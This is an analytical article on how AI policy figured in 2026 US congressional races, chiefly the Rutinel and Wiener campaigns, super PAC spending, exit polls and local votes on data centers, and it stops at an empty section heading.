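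Rutinel's record on meat and oil gave his opponents plenty to criticize. The *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, ran a series of stories about his past, and *Colorado Dem Manny Rutinel Flip Flops on Meat and Oil* (Barton, 2026) summarized them on election night. At an animal-law conference in October 2024, Rutinel said his "whole job" at the environmental group Earthjustice was to sue large meat companies "for all they're worth". He had also coauthored an article proposing to pay meat producers to grow plants instead of raising livestock.

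As a candidate, Rutinel called himself a friend to ranchers and said he had not been a vegan for several years. The site also found blog posts from 2013 and 2014 in which he praised socialism. A campaign spokesman replied, "Manny is not a vegan or a socialist."

Barton attributed the result to Rutinel's effort to present himself as a moderate. That may have helped, but Barton offered no evidence about how voters saw Rutinel, and Democrats did well across Colorado that night. They also took the 4th and 5th districts from Republicans, and their candidate for governor, Attorney General Phil Weiser, won by almost 28 points. The stories about meat and oil may have lost Rutinel some votes, but he won by a wide margin.

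Outside groups paid for much of the advertising. House Majority PAC alone had reserved millions of dollars in ads by July. The Public First network's $600,000 was too small a share of the total to explain a victory this large.

Forecasters had rated the race a toss-up in July, and *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (Doerfler, 2026) called the result an upset. The state certified the results on November 27, with Rutinel winning 55.51% of the vote to Evans's 40.6% (Focal News, *Colorado Certifies 2026 Election*, 2026). Republican officials in six counties refused to certify their local results (Robinson, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, 2026). The six did not include Adams, Larimer or Weld, and the refusals had no legal effect.

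### Where Rutinel and Evans stood on AI law

Rutinel, Bird and Evans were all in the Colorado House when it passed the AI act in May 2024. Rutinel sponsored the act, Bird opposed it, and most of Evans's fellow Republicans voted against it.

Rutinel's position changed, at least in practice. In 2024 he defended the act's requirements as reasonable. By August 2025, when Polis called a special session partly to deal with the act, Democrats were divided over who should be liable when an AI system makes a harmful mistake, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). Legislators ended the session by delaying the act. It is hard to establish what Rutinel thought of the delay, but in May 2026, seven weeks before his primary, he cosponsored the bill that repealed the act and dropped its duty to prevent discrimination.

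Rutinel may have made that choice because he came to agree with critics that the first law required too much of businesses, or because he preferred a modest law to a stronger one that xAI and the Justice Department might defeat in court. His name on the bill is consistent with either reason. The change also had a political advantage, because an opponent could no longer accuse him of insisting on the original version.

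Rutinel said little in public about what Congress should do about AI. When a debate moderator asked the primary candidates how they would regulate AI and data centers, he said the district needed someone who understood the technology and would "stand up to these artificial intelligence companies." Transformer's account of his answer included no specific policy. He and Bird both wanted to join the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation.

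Evans already sat on that committee. In May 2025, it added to the Republicans' budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI and automated decision-making. The ban would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI act. Weiser, whose office was responsible for enforcement, helped lead 40 state attorneys general from both parties in opposing the ban (Colorado Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs*, 2025).

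Evans voted for the budget bill on the House floor later that month, with the ban still in it, and the bill passed by 215 votes to 214. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Evans's vote helped the ban get through the House, but it is weak evidence of his views on AI, because the bill was more than 1,000 pages long and contained most of Trump's program on taxes, immigration and health spending. A Republican who disliked the ban would have had to vote against the whole bill to oppose it.

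### How visible was the AI law?

Rutinel's homepage attacked Evans over food stamps and Medicaid, which the budget bill cut, but did not mention AI. He could easily have used the same bill to bring up AI, by telling voters that Evans had tried to cancel a Colorado law that protected them when a computer program rejected them for a job or an apartment.

The Latino Victory Fund's ads on Google and Meta's platforms did not appear to focus on AI either. Transformer found that they were about immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights. The most likely explanation is that the group followed the campaign's April media kit. Super PACs may not coordinate with candidates, but campaigns often publish guides on their websites partly so that super PACs can read them. Manny for Colorado's kit specified which voters "need to see" its message on YouTube, on streaming television or in the mail.

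The guide's message was that fighting Trump was personal for Rutinel, the son of an immigrant, and that Bird was the only Democrat to side with Republicans on ICE. One of the fund's ads made the same two points in nearly the same words, so the fund used Public First's $2 million to repeat what Rutinel's campaign was already telling voters.

Voters who followed local news closely could still have learned about the law. Six days before the primary, Axios described Bird's opposition to it in its article on tech donors. The debate question also gave viewers some idea of Rutinel's attitude to AI companies. On Election Day, Curi listed the district among the races that would show how vocal the AI safety movement would be in the next Congress. But that article was for readers who follow national policy, and it appeared after most Coloradans had voted by mail.

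The law was also awkward to campaign on. Rutinel could have said he sponsored the country's first broad AI law, but he would have had to explain why the state never enforced it and why he helped to repeal it. Evans could have attacked the law as bad for business, but the legislature had already replaced it with broad support from both parties. Both candidates had simpler subjects to campaign on that more voters cared about.

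The evidence is stronger for the primary and for Rutinel's side than for the last two months of the race. Evans or a business group may have raised the AI act in a mailer, an endorsement or a fall debate. If so, the act did not become a prominent issue, and Rutinel still won easily.

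## How did Scott Wiener win in San Francisco?

Scott Wiener defeated Connie Chan, another Democrat, by 55.5% to 44.5% in the returns available the day after the election. He had more experience than Chan, an earlier start and more than three times as much money behind him. Perhaps a sixth of that money came from the Public First network, and Chan's campaign attacked him over his support from the AI industry. Wiener and Chan disagreed less about regulation itself, since both wanted more of it and thought states should stay free to pass their own AI laws.

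### An open seat in San Francisco

California's 11th district covers most of San Francisco. Kamala Harris beat Donald Trump there 82% to 14% in 2024, so the only serious contest was among Democrats. The race was the city's first for an open House seat in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

In 2023 Wiener formed a committee to explore a run for Nancy Pelosi's seat, but said he would not compete for it until she retired. In October 2025 he entered the race without waiting for her, partly because Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive Democrat, was already running. Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks later.

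Eight Democrats, two Republicans and one candidate with no party preference ran in the June primary, according to the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 11*. Three of them had a realistic chance. Wiener had built his reputation on housing. Chan, who moved from Hong Kong as a teenager, represented the Richmond District on the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Chakrabarti made more than $100 million as one of the first engineers at the payments company Stripe and was later chief of staff to Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

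Pelosi endorsed Chan a few weeks before the primary. "I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said, according to ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election* (2026). Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but she did not mention AI in those remarks.

Wiener had 41% of the vote in preliminary results, Chan about 29% and Chakrabarti nearly 15%, according to *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026). Nearly 51% of the city's registered voters cast ballots (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2026).

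Chakrabarti had spent more than $8 million, and polls had suggested a closer race for second place. *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), from the left-leaning local news site 48 Hills, called those polls untrustworthy. The Frisc (2026), another local site, said Chakrabarti had hurt himself by relying on his connection to Ocasio-Cortez, who refused to endorse him.

With Chakrabarti out, voters lost the candidate with the most ambitious AI plans. He wanted a federal agency that would test AI models and license companies to train them, and he wanted the public to own part of those companies. He told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that other proposals were "nothing near the scale of the problem."

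### Housing, work and Gaza

Housing was the clearest difference between Wiener and Chan. Wiener is one of California's leading advocates of building more homes, and in 2025 he passed SB 79, which allows denser housing near public transit. During the campaign he proposed building eight million homes, according to Mission Local (2026). His campaign portrayed Chan as a supervisor who blocked housing and almost everything else.

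Chan ran on what she called a "working people's agenda" and an immigrant agenda, including free tuition at City College of San Francisco. At a Democratic club in June she called for taxing the rich, which Wiener avoided doing, according to 48 Hills' *Wiener starts November race by attacking Chan* (2026). His platform did include a tax on AI companies and on industries that use AI to raise their profits.

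48 Hills described Wiener as the candidate of the tech and real estate industries. His fundraising in 2020, well before he wrote an AI bill, gives that some support. Of the $1.1 million he raised that year, about 31% came from real estate and 15% from tech. Another 11% came from labor unions, a third of it from building trades unions, whose members benefit when the state builds more.

Both sides of the debate over Gaza criticized Wiener. On January 7 he declined to say whether Israel was committing genocide there. Four days later, after an uproar, he said he considered the Israeli government's actions genocide. Many people in the Jewish community strongly disagreed, and he gave up his post as co-chair of the state legislature's Jewish caucus. In June, protesters at San Francisco's Trans March confronted him over Israel. He left early and called the incident antisemitic.

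### Where Wiener and Chan stood on AI

In May, Mission Local (2026) published the details of Wiener's tech platform. He wanted national AI safety rules modeled on his California laws, with some tougher additions. Outside experts would check that large developers met minimum safety standards, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies that failed would face large fines. If a company paid the fine and carried on, a court could order it to stop developing the model, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

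Chan had not published a tech platform by then, but she had set out her views in the April interview. She doubted that AI was advancing as fast as the industry claimed and thought it might be a bubble. "AI is really automation and algorithms, maybe on steroids," she said. She wanted separate rules for AI in health care, entertainment, education and the workplace, with safety and jobs as the priorities. For example, she wanted rules to make sure that AI used for diagnosis in a clinic was safe and did not replace medical staff.

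| Issue | Wiener | Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Safety rules for the largest AI developers | Rules for each field in which people use AI |
| State AI laws | Opposed broad preemption | Wanted states and cities to be free to go further than Congress |
| New data centers | Opposed a moratorium; wanted fees, green power and recycled water | Supported a moratorium |
| Job losses | Better unemployment benefits and Medicare for All | Regulation to prevent large losses |

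Chan's approach was closer to the Colorado AI Act than to SB 53 because she focused on how hospitals, schools and employers use AI. She was also stricter than Wiener on data centers. Voters worried mainly about engineered viruses or AI systems escaping human control had good reason to prefer Wiener, while those worried about losing a job to software might have preferred Chan.

San Franciscans therefore had a choice about which dangers Congress should deal with first, but no candidate in November opposed state regulation of AI. A voter who wanted light regulation and one national rulebook, as Leading the Future does, had nobody to vote for. Even Chakrabarti had said that a federal law should leave states room to go further.

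### How Wiener presented his AI laws

Wiener used SB 1047 and SB 53 mainly as evidence that he could get difficult laws passed. He began working on AI safety in 2023, after meeting San Franciscans who feared that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, help create biological weapons or act beyond human control. After SB 1047 failed, he came back with a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law. He spoke in similar terms about his earlier law on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites equally. He told Mission Local that it had been a "brutal fight" against the telecom and cable companies, and that he now wanted to take both that law and SB 53 national.

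Wiener's spokesman, Joe Arellano, argued that Wiener had written major AI safety laws that the rest of the country was using as a model, and "won't be learning on the job like Supervisor Chan," according to *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic*, an article on the local news site Gazetteer SF.

This was a fair description of SB 53's influence, since New York had rewritten the RAISE Act to resemble it. But Wiener declined the April interview on AI, social media and cryptocurrency that Chan and Chakrabarti both did, although he had given the same site an interview on foreign policy.

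There seems to be no public polling on how much AI mattered to the district's voters or whether they had heard of SB 53, so how much the AI laws helped Wiener is largely guesswork. They may have mattered most as part of his long record. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a project of two universities, had named him the most effective state legislator of the 2023–2024 session, and AI was only a small part of his work in those years.

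### The chatbot

AI featured most prominently in the race in August, when Wiener's campaign launched a chatbot that posed as Chan. The bot ran on Anthropic's Claude at ConnieChan.ai, and the campaign promoted it on billboards. It introduced itself as the first AI "trained to say 'no' to anything you ask," according to Gazetteer SF. Visitors could ask about Chan's record on housing, public transit and police surveillance tools, but AI policy was not among the main subjects.

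Wiener's campaign said the bot answered more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours. Critics said some of its answers used stereotypes about Chan's accent and citizenship, and Pelosi and other leading Democrats condemned it. Wiener first defended the bot as a parody and accused Chan's staff of flooding it with "malicious" questions to provoke an offensive reply, which Chan denied. Wiener's campaign said the bot had rejected those attempts. He then took it down on August 7, admitted it had "missed the mark" and apologized, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026).

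The episode was especially awkward for Wiener because he was known for AI safety and had asked AI developers to plan for foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that people will try to make a political chatbot say something offensive. David Evan Harris, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that AI systems have a well-known record of racial and gender bias, so a campaign should expect offensive answers and not just blame hostile users.

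Wiener's own platform called for disclosure on AI-generated content and a right to sue people who use deepfakes to cause harm. The bot told visitors it was an AI, so it probably met the disclosure standard. Harris objected to the impersonation itself, even as an open parody.

48 Hills' *Wiener’s racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) connected the bot with Anthropic's support for Wiener. That connection is weak, because any business or campaign can pay to use Claude, and using it doesn't show who funds whom. But the bot made it easy for Chan's campaign to bring up the money.

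### The dispute over Anthropic's money

Anthropic, which has its headquarters in the district Wiener was running to represent, helped fund a group supporting him. In February, the company gave $20 million to Public First, which was backing candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By April, Chakrabarti was complaining about AI money in the race.

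The first reported sum was $500,000, which Public First had given by August to a separate PAC that supported Wiener. Gazetteer SF added a note to its article clarifying that none of this money had gone to his campaign. In October, the press reported "another" $3 million from Public First Action. If that was on top of the $500,000, the total was about $3.5 million.

Chakrabarti argued that the money was a reward. He said Wiener had worked with AI companies to "water down" California's rules, including by cutting penalties from $10 million to $1 million, an amount he said the companies spend "every 20 minutes." According to New India Abroad, Chakrabarti said Wiener could then claim to be regulating AI while the companies carried on "pretty much unchecked."

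Chakrabarti had a point about the law, since SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 and a fine of $1 million means little to a company with billions in revenue. But Wiener wrote SB 53 only after Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which most AI companies opposed. Wiener's 2026 platform also included independent checks on safety testing. A politician trying to please the industry as a whole would have left these out, because most AI companies have been reluctant to accept them.

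Chan's spokesman, Ian Krager, made a broader charge, saying the chatbot removed any doubt that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI." Chan had promised not to take money from corporate PACs. "Big AI" is misleading because the largest AI companies disagreed about Wiener's bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI's president was funding the network that wanted Congress to override laws like it.

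Wiener's side answered that Public First backed him because he had already passed AI laws, and that he had not passed them to win its backing. The dates support this, since he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, long before Public First existed.

However, a member of Congress who expects to need $3 million again in 2028 has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who provided it, whatever he did in 2024. A conflict of interest would be easiest to see on questions where Anthropic's interests differ from those of safety advocates, such as limits on data centers or on the company's pace of development. Wiener opposed a data center moratorium and Chan supported one, but there is no evidence that the money influenced Wiener's position. Anthropic had also barred Public First from spending its gift on elections, though this condition may have had little effect.

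### A divided industry, and an absent super PAC

People in the tech industry had reasons to take different sides. Investors who fund open models had disliked SB 1047, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. Yet Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, joined Wiener in March to promote SB 1074. That bill would make it easier to sue companies for anti-competitive behavior if they are worth more than $1 trillion and have more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. Start-ups and their investors could gain from it at the expense of companies like Google and Apple.

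Chakrabarti's wealth also came from tech, and he wanted to turn failing AI companies into public utilities. So a tech background was a poor predictor of what a candidate in the race wanted from AI law.

The views of ordinary tech employees are harder to trace. For the Colorado race, Axios added up direct donations to Rutinel from workers at four AI companies, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for Wiener and Chan.

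Leading the Future spent nothing against Wiener, according to the federal filings that PaidForPolitics compiled, even though he wrote the law that New York copied and the network spent heavily against Bores. It could have afforded to oppose Wiener too, since in February it planned to spend $125 million over the year.

The network does not appear to have explained its absence, but Chan is one likely reason. She opposed preemption and wanted to stop new data centers, so if Wiener had lost in November, the seat would have gone to someone at least as hostile to the network's aims as he was. The network had attacked Bores in New York despite a similar problem, but by the fall it was spending far less on elections overall.

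The June primary needs a different explanation, because San Franciscans voted three weeks before New Yorkers. The top two candidates would advance, and Wiener was leading the polls, so keeping him out would have been expensive and would probably have failed.

### The result

Wiener led 57% to 43% in the first returns on election night, with 29% of the votes counted (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). By the next day he led 55.46% to 44.54% (The Advocate, 2026, *Scott Wiener elected San Francisco’s first out gay member of Congress*). Chan conceded that evening. She expected later ballots to narrow the gap but no longer saw a path to victory (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*).

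August polls put Chan within five points of Wiener, whose lead had shrunk since Pelosi's endorsement. He won by about 11 points, so the chatbot seems to have done him no lasting harm. The polls may also have been wrong, as they were before the primary.

Wiener led Chan by about 12 points in June and by almost the same margin in November. Between the two elections, Wiener gained 14 points and Chan gained 16, which suggests that voters for the other nine candidates split fairly evenly. The comparison is rough because more people vote in November and both sets of figures come from incomplete counts.

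The vote also resembled those in Wiener's earlier races. He had twice run for the state Senate against a Democrat to his left, in a district that covers all of San Francisco and a small area to its south.

| Year | Office | Opponent | Wiener | Opponent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | State Senate | Jane Kim | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 2020 | State Senate | Jackie Fielder | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| 2026 | US House | Connie Chan | 55.5% (November 4 returns) | 44.5% (November 4 returns) |

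Both Senate races took place before Wiener had worked on AI safety and before any AI company was funding a super PAC. San Francisco Democrats have long been divided over housing and business, and Wiener's side has usually been a little larger. He did not need an AI law to get about 55% of the vote there, although the law may have won over some voters and his donors may have put off others.

Turnout also helped Wiener. He won by his largest margins in parts of the city where many people voted (Waldron, 2026, *Maps*).

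Local coverage explained Wiener's win by ordinary campaign advantages, while The Information presented it as the politician behind California's AI safety law going to Washington. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least $18 million in spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Without the roughly $3 million from the Public First network, his side would still have had about three times as much as hers. Most of the network's money came late in a race that Wiener had led since the spring.

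## What do the results say about voters' views of state AI laws?

The 2026 results are poor evidence of what voters think of state AI laws. National polls show wide support for regulating AI, and large majorities of voters opposed new data centers near their homes. But the published exit polls covered data centers, not laws like the Colorado AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Rutinel was also the only one of the three sponsors who faced a Republican in November. He won by about four points more than the swing in the rest of Colorado would predict, a difference small enough to have many causes.

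It helps to ask separately whether voters favor state AI laws, whether AI affected their votes, and whether sponsoring a law helped or hurt a candidate. People can favor such laws without thinking about them when they vote, and they can vote partly because of AI without knowing that a candidate wrote a law about it.

### Do voters favor state AI laws?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In the results, published in April 2025, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far.

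In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Four in five chose the rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt. The nonprofit wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so it had no obvious reason to want that answer.

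Neither question was about state regulation of AI. Someone who wanted one strict federal law and no state laws would have given Pew the same answer as someone who wanted Colorado to regulate AI on its own. Leading the Future and Public First both say they support federal rules, so either could cite Pew's 58% as support for its position.

A 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found voters opposed to blocking state AI laws by about three to one. The institute is a conservative research group that campaigned against preemption, so its result deserves more caution than Pew's. Answers probably also depend a good deal on the wording. For example, voters may oppose a bill when asked whether Congress should stop states from protecting their residents, but support the same bill when asked whether companies should follow one national standard instead of 50.

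These polls measured opinions about the general idea of AI rules. Pollsters didn't ask whether a retailer should have to explain a rejection to a job applicant, or whether an AI developer should publish a safety framework. Gallup's question mentioned one drawback, slower development, but the main complaint about the Colorado AI Act was the expense for ordinary employers. Voters who like the idea of AI rules might like a particular law less after hearing its drawbacks, or more after hearing its benefits.

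### Did AI affect how people voted?

Supporters of regulation most often quote a figure from NBC's exit poll. Gage's guide reports it as 56% of voters calling "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, which sounds like evidence that most voters had AI policy in mind.

Other accounts describe a narrower question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both refer to "AI data centers", the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A voter worried about engineered viruses or biased hiring software could include those worries under "AI and data centers", but would have little reason to mention them when asked about "AI data centers". CBS News discussed the answers entirely in terms of data centers, so they probably measure voters' feelings about data center construction.

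The form of the question also helped produce a high number, because voters who rate each issue separately can call any number of them major factors. For example, an Ohio voter who is angry about her electricity bill, grocery prices, her health insurance and President Trump can truthfully call all four major factors. If she blames data centers for her bill, she can call them a fifth.

Many voters care about data centers, but a voter who has to pick one issue will probably pick something else. In NBC's October poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, and the largest group named the cost of living. CBS News likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

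Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors building data centers, argued that even 3% was a sign of remarkable change, since almost nobody would have given that answer in 2024. It also pointed out that voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity prices, so some of the people who named the cost of living may have been thinking of data centers too. Both points are reasonable, but blaming data centers for higher bills is very different from having an opinion about safety reports or impact assessments.

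It is unclear whether opposition to data centers changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had helped Democratic candidates. But Democrats won the election easily, so most members of almost any large group will have voted for them. The same exit poll found that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area. They still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so for them, at least, party outweighed the issue.

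In a second exit poll, by the Democratic firm Hart Research, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races. This means more voters trusted or agreed with Democrats on the issue, but many of those voters would have chosen a Democrat anyway. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, publicized the poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

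### How much better did Rutinel do than expected?

A candidate's partisan baseline is the result any candidate from the same party could expect in the same district and year. If sponsoring an AI law had won or lost Rutinel many votes, his result should differ from that baseline.

The simplest baseline is the previous election's result. The Democrat in Colorado's 8th district lost by 0.8 points in 2024, and Rutinel won by 14.9 in 2026, so the margin moved 15.7 points toward the Democrats.

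Most of that movement was statewide. The table shows the margin between the Democrat and the Republican in each of Colorado's eight districts. The swings come from unrounded figures, so a few differ by 0.1 from what the margins shown would give.

| District | 2024 margin | 2026 margin | Swing toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Democrat by 55.0 | Democrat by 64.2 | 9.3 |
| 2nd | Democrat by 39.4 | Democrat by 51.3 | 11.8 |
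| 3rd | Republican by 5.0 | Republican by 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4th | Republican by 11.6 | Democrat by 0.9 | 12.5 |
| 5th | Republican by 13.8 | Democrat by 5.1 | 18.9 |
| 6th | Democrat by 20.5 | Democrat by 34.6 | 14.1 |
| 7th | Democrat by 14.2 | Democrat by 24.6 | 10.4 |
| 8th (Rutinel) | Republican by 0.8 | Democrat by 14.9 | 15.7 |

The swing averaged 11.5 points both across the other seven districts and across the 3rd, 4th and 5th alone, which like the 8th had Republican incumbents. An ordinary Democrat in the 8th could therefore have expected to win by 11.5 − 0.8 = 10.7 points. Rutinel won by 14.9, which is 4.2 points more.

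A national baseline gives a similar answer. The Cook Political Report rated the district exactly even, meaning it votes about the way the country does. In July, Democrats led Republicans by 53% to 42% among likely voters, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. On that basis, a typical Democrat would have won the district by about 11 points, and Rutinel did about four points better. This estimate is rough because it uses a summer poll in place of the national result.

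Four points is well within the normal variation between districts. The swings in the other seven districts ranged from 3.2 to 18.9 points and typically differed from their average by nearly five points. Jessica Killin, who took the 5th district from a Republican, had a bigger swing than Rutinel and had not sponsored a state AI law.

The comparison also doesn't account for differences between the 2024 and 2026 races in the 8th. The incumbent was a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Incumbents usually do a little better than other candidates, so Rutinel may have beaten his true baseline by more than four points. On the other hand, he had raised about $2 million more than Evans by mid-October. The district also has the state's largest share of Latino residents, and if Latino voters moved toward Democrats more than other voters did, any Democrat would have gained more there than elsewhere.

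In a September poll of 400 likely voters in the district by the Republican firm McLaughlin and Associates, an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican tied at 47%, while Evans led Rutinel 48% to 46%. So Rutinel did no better than the unnamed Democrat, and perhaps slightly worse. The poll was conducted for a group that supported Evans and was far off the final result, but it gives no sign that Rutinel had a personal advantage, from an AI law or anything else.

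Even if the four points were certainly real, they would be the combined effect of everything particular to that race. The AI law could have gained Rutinel one point and his other strengths three, or it could equally have lost him one point while his other strengths gained him five. Since neither candidate emphasized the law much, its effect was most likely close to zero.

To find an effect this small, a researcher would need many more sponsors in suitable races, and 2026 had only one such race. Suppose sponsoring an AI law added one point to a candidate's result, and results normally varied by about five points around the baseline for unrelated reasons. The uncertainty in a group's average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so with 25 sponsors it would be 5 ÷ √25 = 1 point, as large as the effect itself. About 100 sponsors would be needed to make a one-point effect convincing,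 because the uncertainty would then be half a point.

### Why the test fails for Wiener and Bores

The baseline measures how much a party's label helps a candidate against the other party. Wiener ran against another Democrat in November, and Bores ran only in a Democratic primary, so the label gave no serious candidate an advantage over the others. A San Francisco district's overwhelming support for Democrats doesn't help predict whether it will prefer Wiener or Chan.

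A rough alternative is to compare Wiener's 2026 result with his earlier elections. His share of the vote was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2020, which doesn't suggest that SB 53 won him votes, but he faced different opponents. Bores had never run for Congress before, so the same comparison isn't possible for him.

These results also can't show how many voters disliked state AI laws, because neither Lasher nor Chan opposed such laws.

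Rutinel's primary is better evidence of voters' views, because Shannon Bird had opposed the Colorado AI Act. He beat her 62.8% to 32.5% in the final count. Democrats who voted in that primary did not consider the law disqualifying, but the campaign was mostly about immigration, so the result doesn't show that they supported the law either.

### Party explains the super PACs' records better than AI policy does

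If voters had rewarded candidates for supporting AI regulation, the Public First network's candidates should have done better in November than Leading the Future's, and at first sight they did. Five of the nine general-election candidates whom Gage lists as backed by Public First won. Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive races that Gage says the network bet on, though they won many safe seats and Florida's 25th district.

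The picture changes once the candidates are sorted by party. The table leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won: Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks | 1 of 5 won: Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won: Jared Moskowitz | 0 of 3 won: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |

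All five Democrats won, whichever network supported them, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First had the better overall record mainly because more of its candidates were Democrats. The totals therefore confound party with AI policy, so a difference caused by one can look like an effect of the other.

The race in Florida's 25th district helps separate the effect of party from that of a candidate's allies in the AI debate. Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. If allies had mattered more than party, Singer should have had the advantage. One race proves little, and a super PAC's support is only a rough guide to a candidate's views on AI. Still, the result matches what party would predict and is the opposite of what a public vote for AI safety would have produced.

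Marques lost in Alabama's 2nd district even though the state had redrawn it to favor Republicans, according to White. Public First had spent $960,000 on him in the primary. Neither his defeat nor Rutinel's victory in Colorado shows whether voters supported AI safeguards.

Overall win rates are an even worse guide, because super PACs choose their races. In one common approach, which White calls "back the winners," a group gives small sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve its record. In 2024, forecasters gave 82% of the candidates endorsed by the crypto group Stand With Crypto at least a 75% chance of winning. A group that did the same in 2026 could advertise many victories without having influenced any of them.

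Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a group led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacked politicians with ties to the AI industry. Gage counts 11 wins in 11 attempts for the two groups. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten different politicians lost. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that swing. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. A swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but local reasons could.

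A similar problem affects Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The magazine had scored every member of Congress from 1, "AI Skeptic", to 5, "AI Booster". It found that of the 15 House Republicans known by the day after the election to have lost, 13 were boosters, including Evans. The article doesn't give the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If nearly nine in ten of them were boosters too, the losers were typical of their party.

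In Newsweek's scores, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close together on safety, jobs, national security and regulation. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Someone who voted for a Democrat over a Republican in 2026 was therefore likely to be choosing a candidate more skeptical of data centers, but not necessarily one keener to regulate AI.

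### The votes against data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio. By Gage's count, opponents of data centers won 40 and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason counted 39 wins. These votes are much more direct evidence of public opinion than any of the congressional races, because people voted on the issue itself, without party labels.

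Public opinion had quickly turned against data centers. In a September 2025 Heatmap poll, the public was evenly split, with 44% supporting them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Opposition was 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 and 61% by the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. The questions differed, and people tend to object more to a data center near them than to one elsewhere, but opposition clearly grew.

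The measures were about land and money. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban on data centers into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data center companies that want tax breaks. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that some measures were responses to specific projects. Places with no project planned had less reason to hold a vote, so the 41 communities were probably more hostile to data centers than average.

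State AI laws and data centers are separate issues. SB 53 prohibits developers from hiding safety incidents, wherever they train their models, but a developer could follow every rule in it and still build a data center that takes a town's water and raises its electricity prices. The Colorado AI Act covered software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, wherever the computers are. A voter could reasonably support a ban on data centers and oppose these laws, or the reverse. Wiener, for example, wrote SB 53 and opposed a moratorium on new data centers.

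Voters' views of data centers and state AI laws may still be connected. People who are angry about data centers may distrust AI companies in general, and so support any law that restricts them. People who want their town to decide about a building may also want their state to decide about AI, and so oppose preemption. A poll could test both ideas by asking the same people about data centers and state AI laws. The ballot measures can't test them because they covered only data centers.

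In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described politicians in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from data center projects that their own leaders had courted. Democrats who took tough positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Like the super PACs' records, these victories are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Democrats were winning unlikely races across the country.

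### What the campaign ads show

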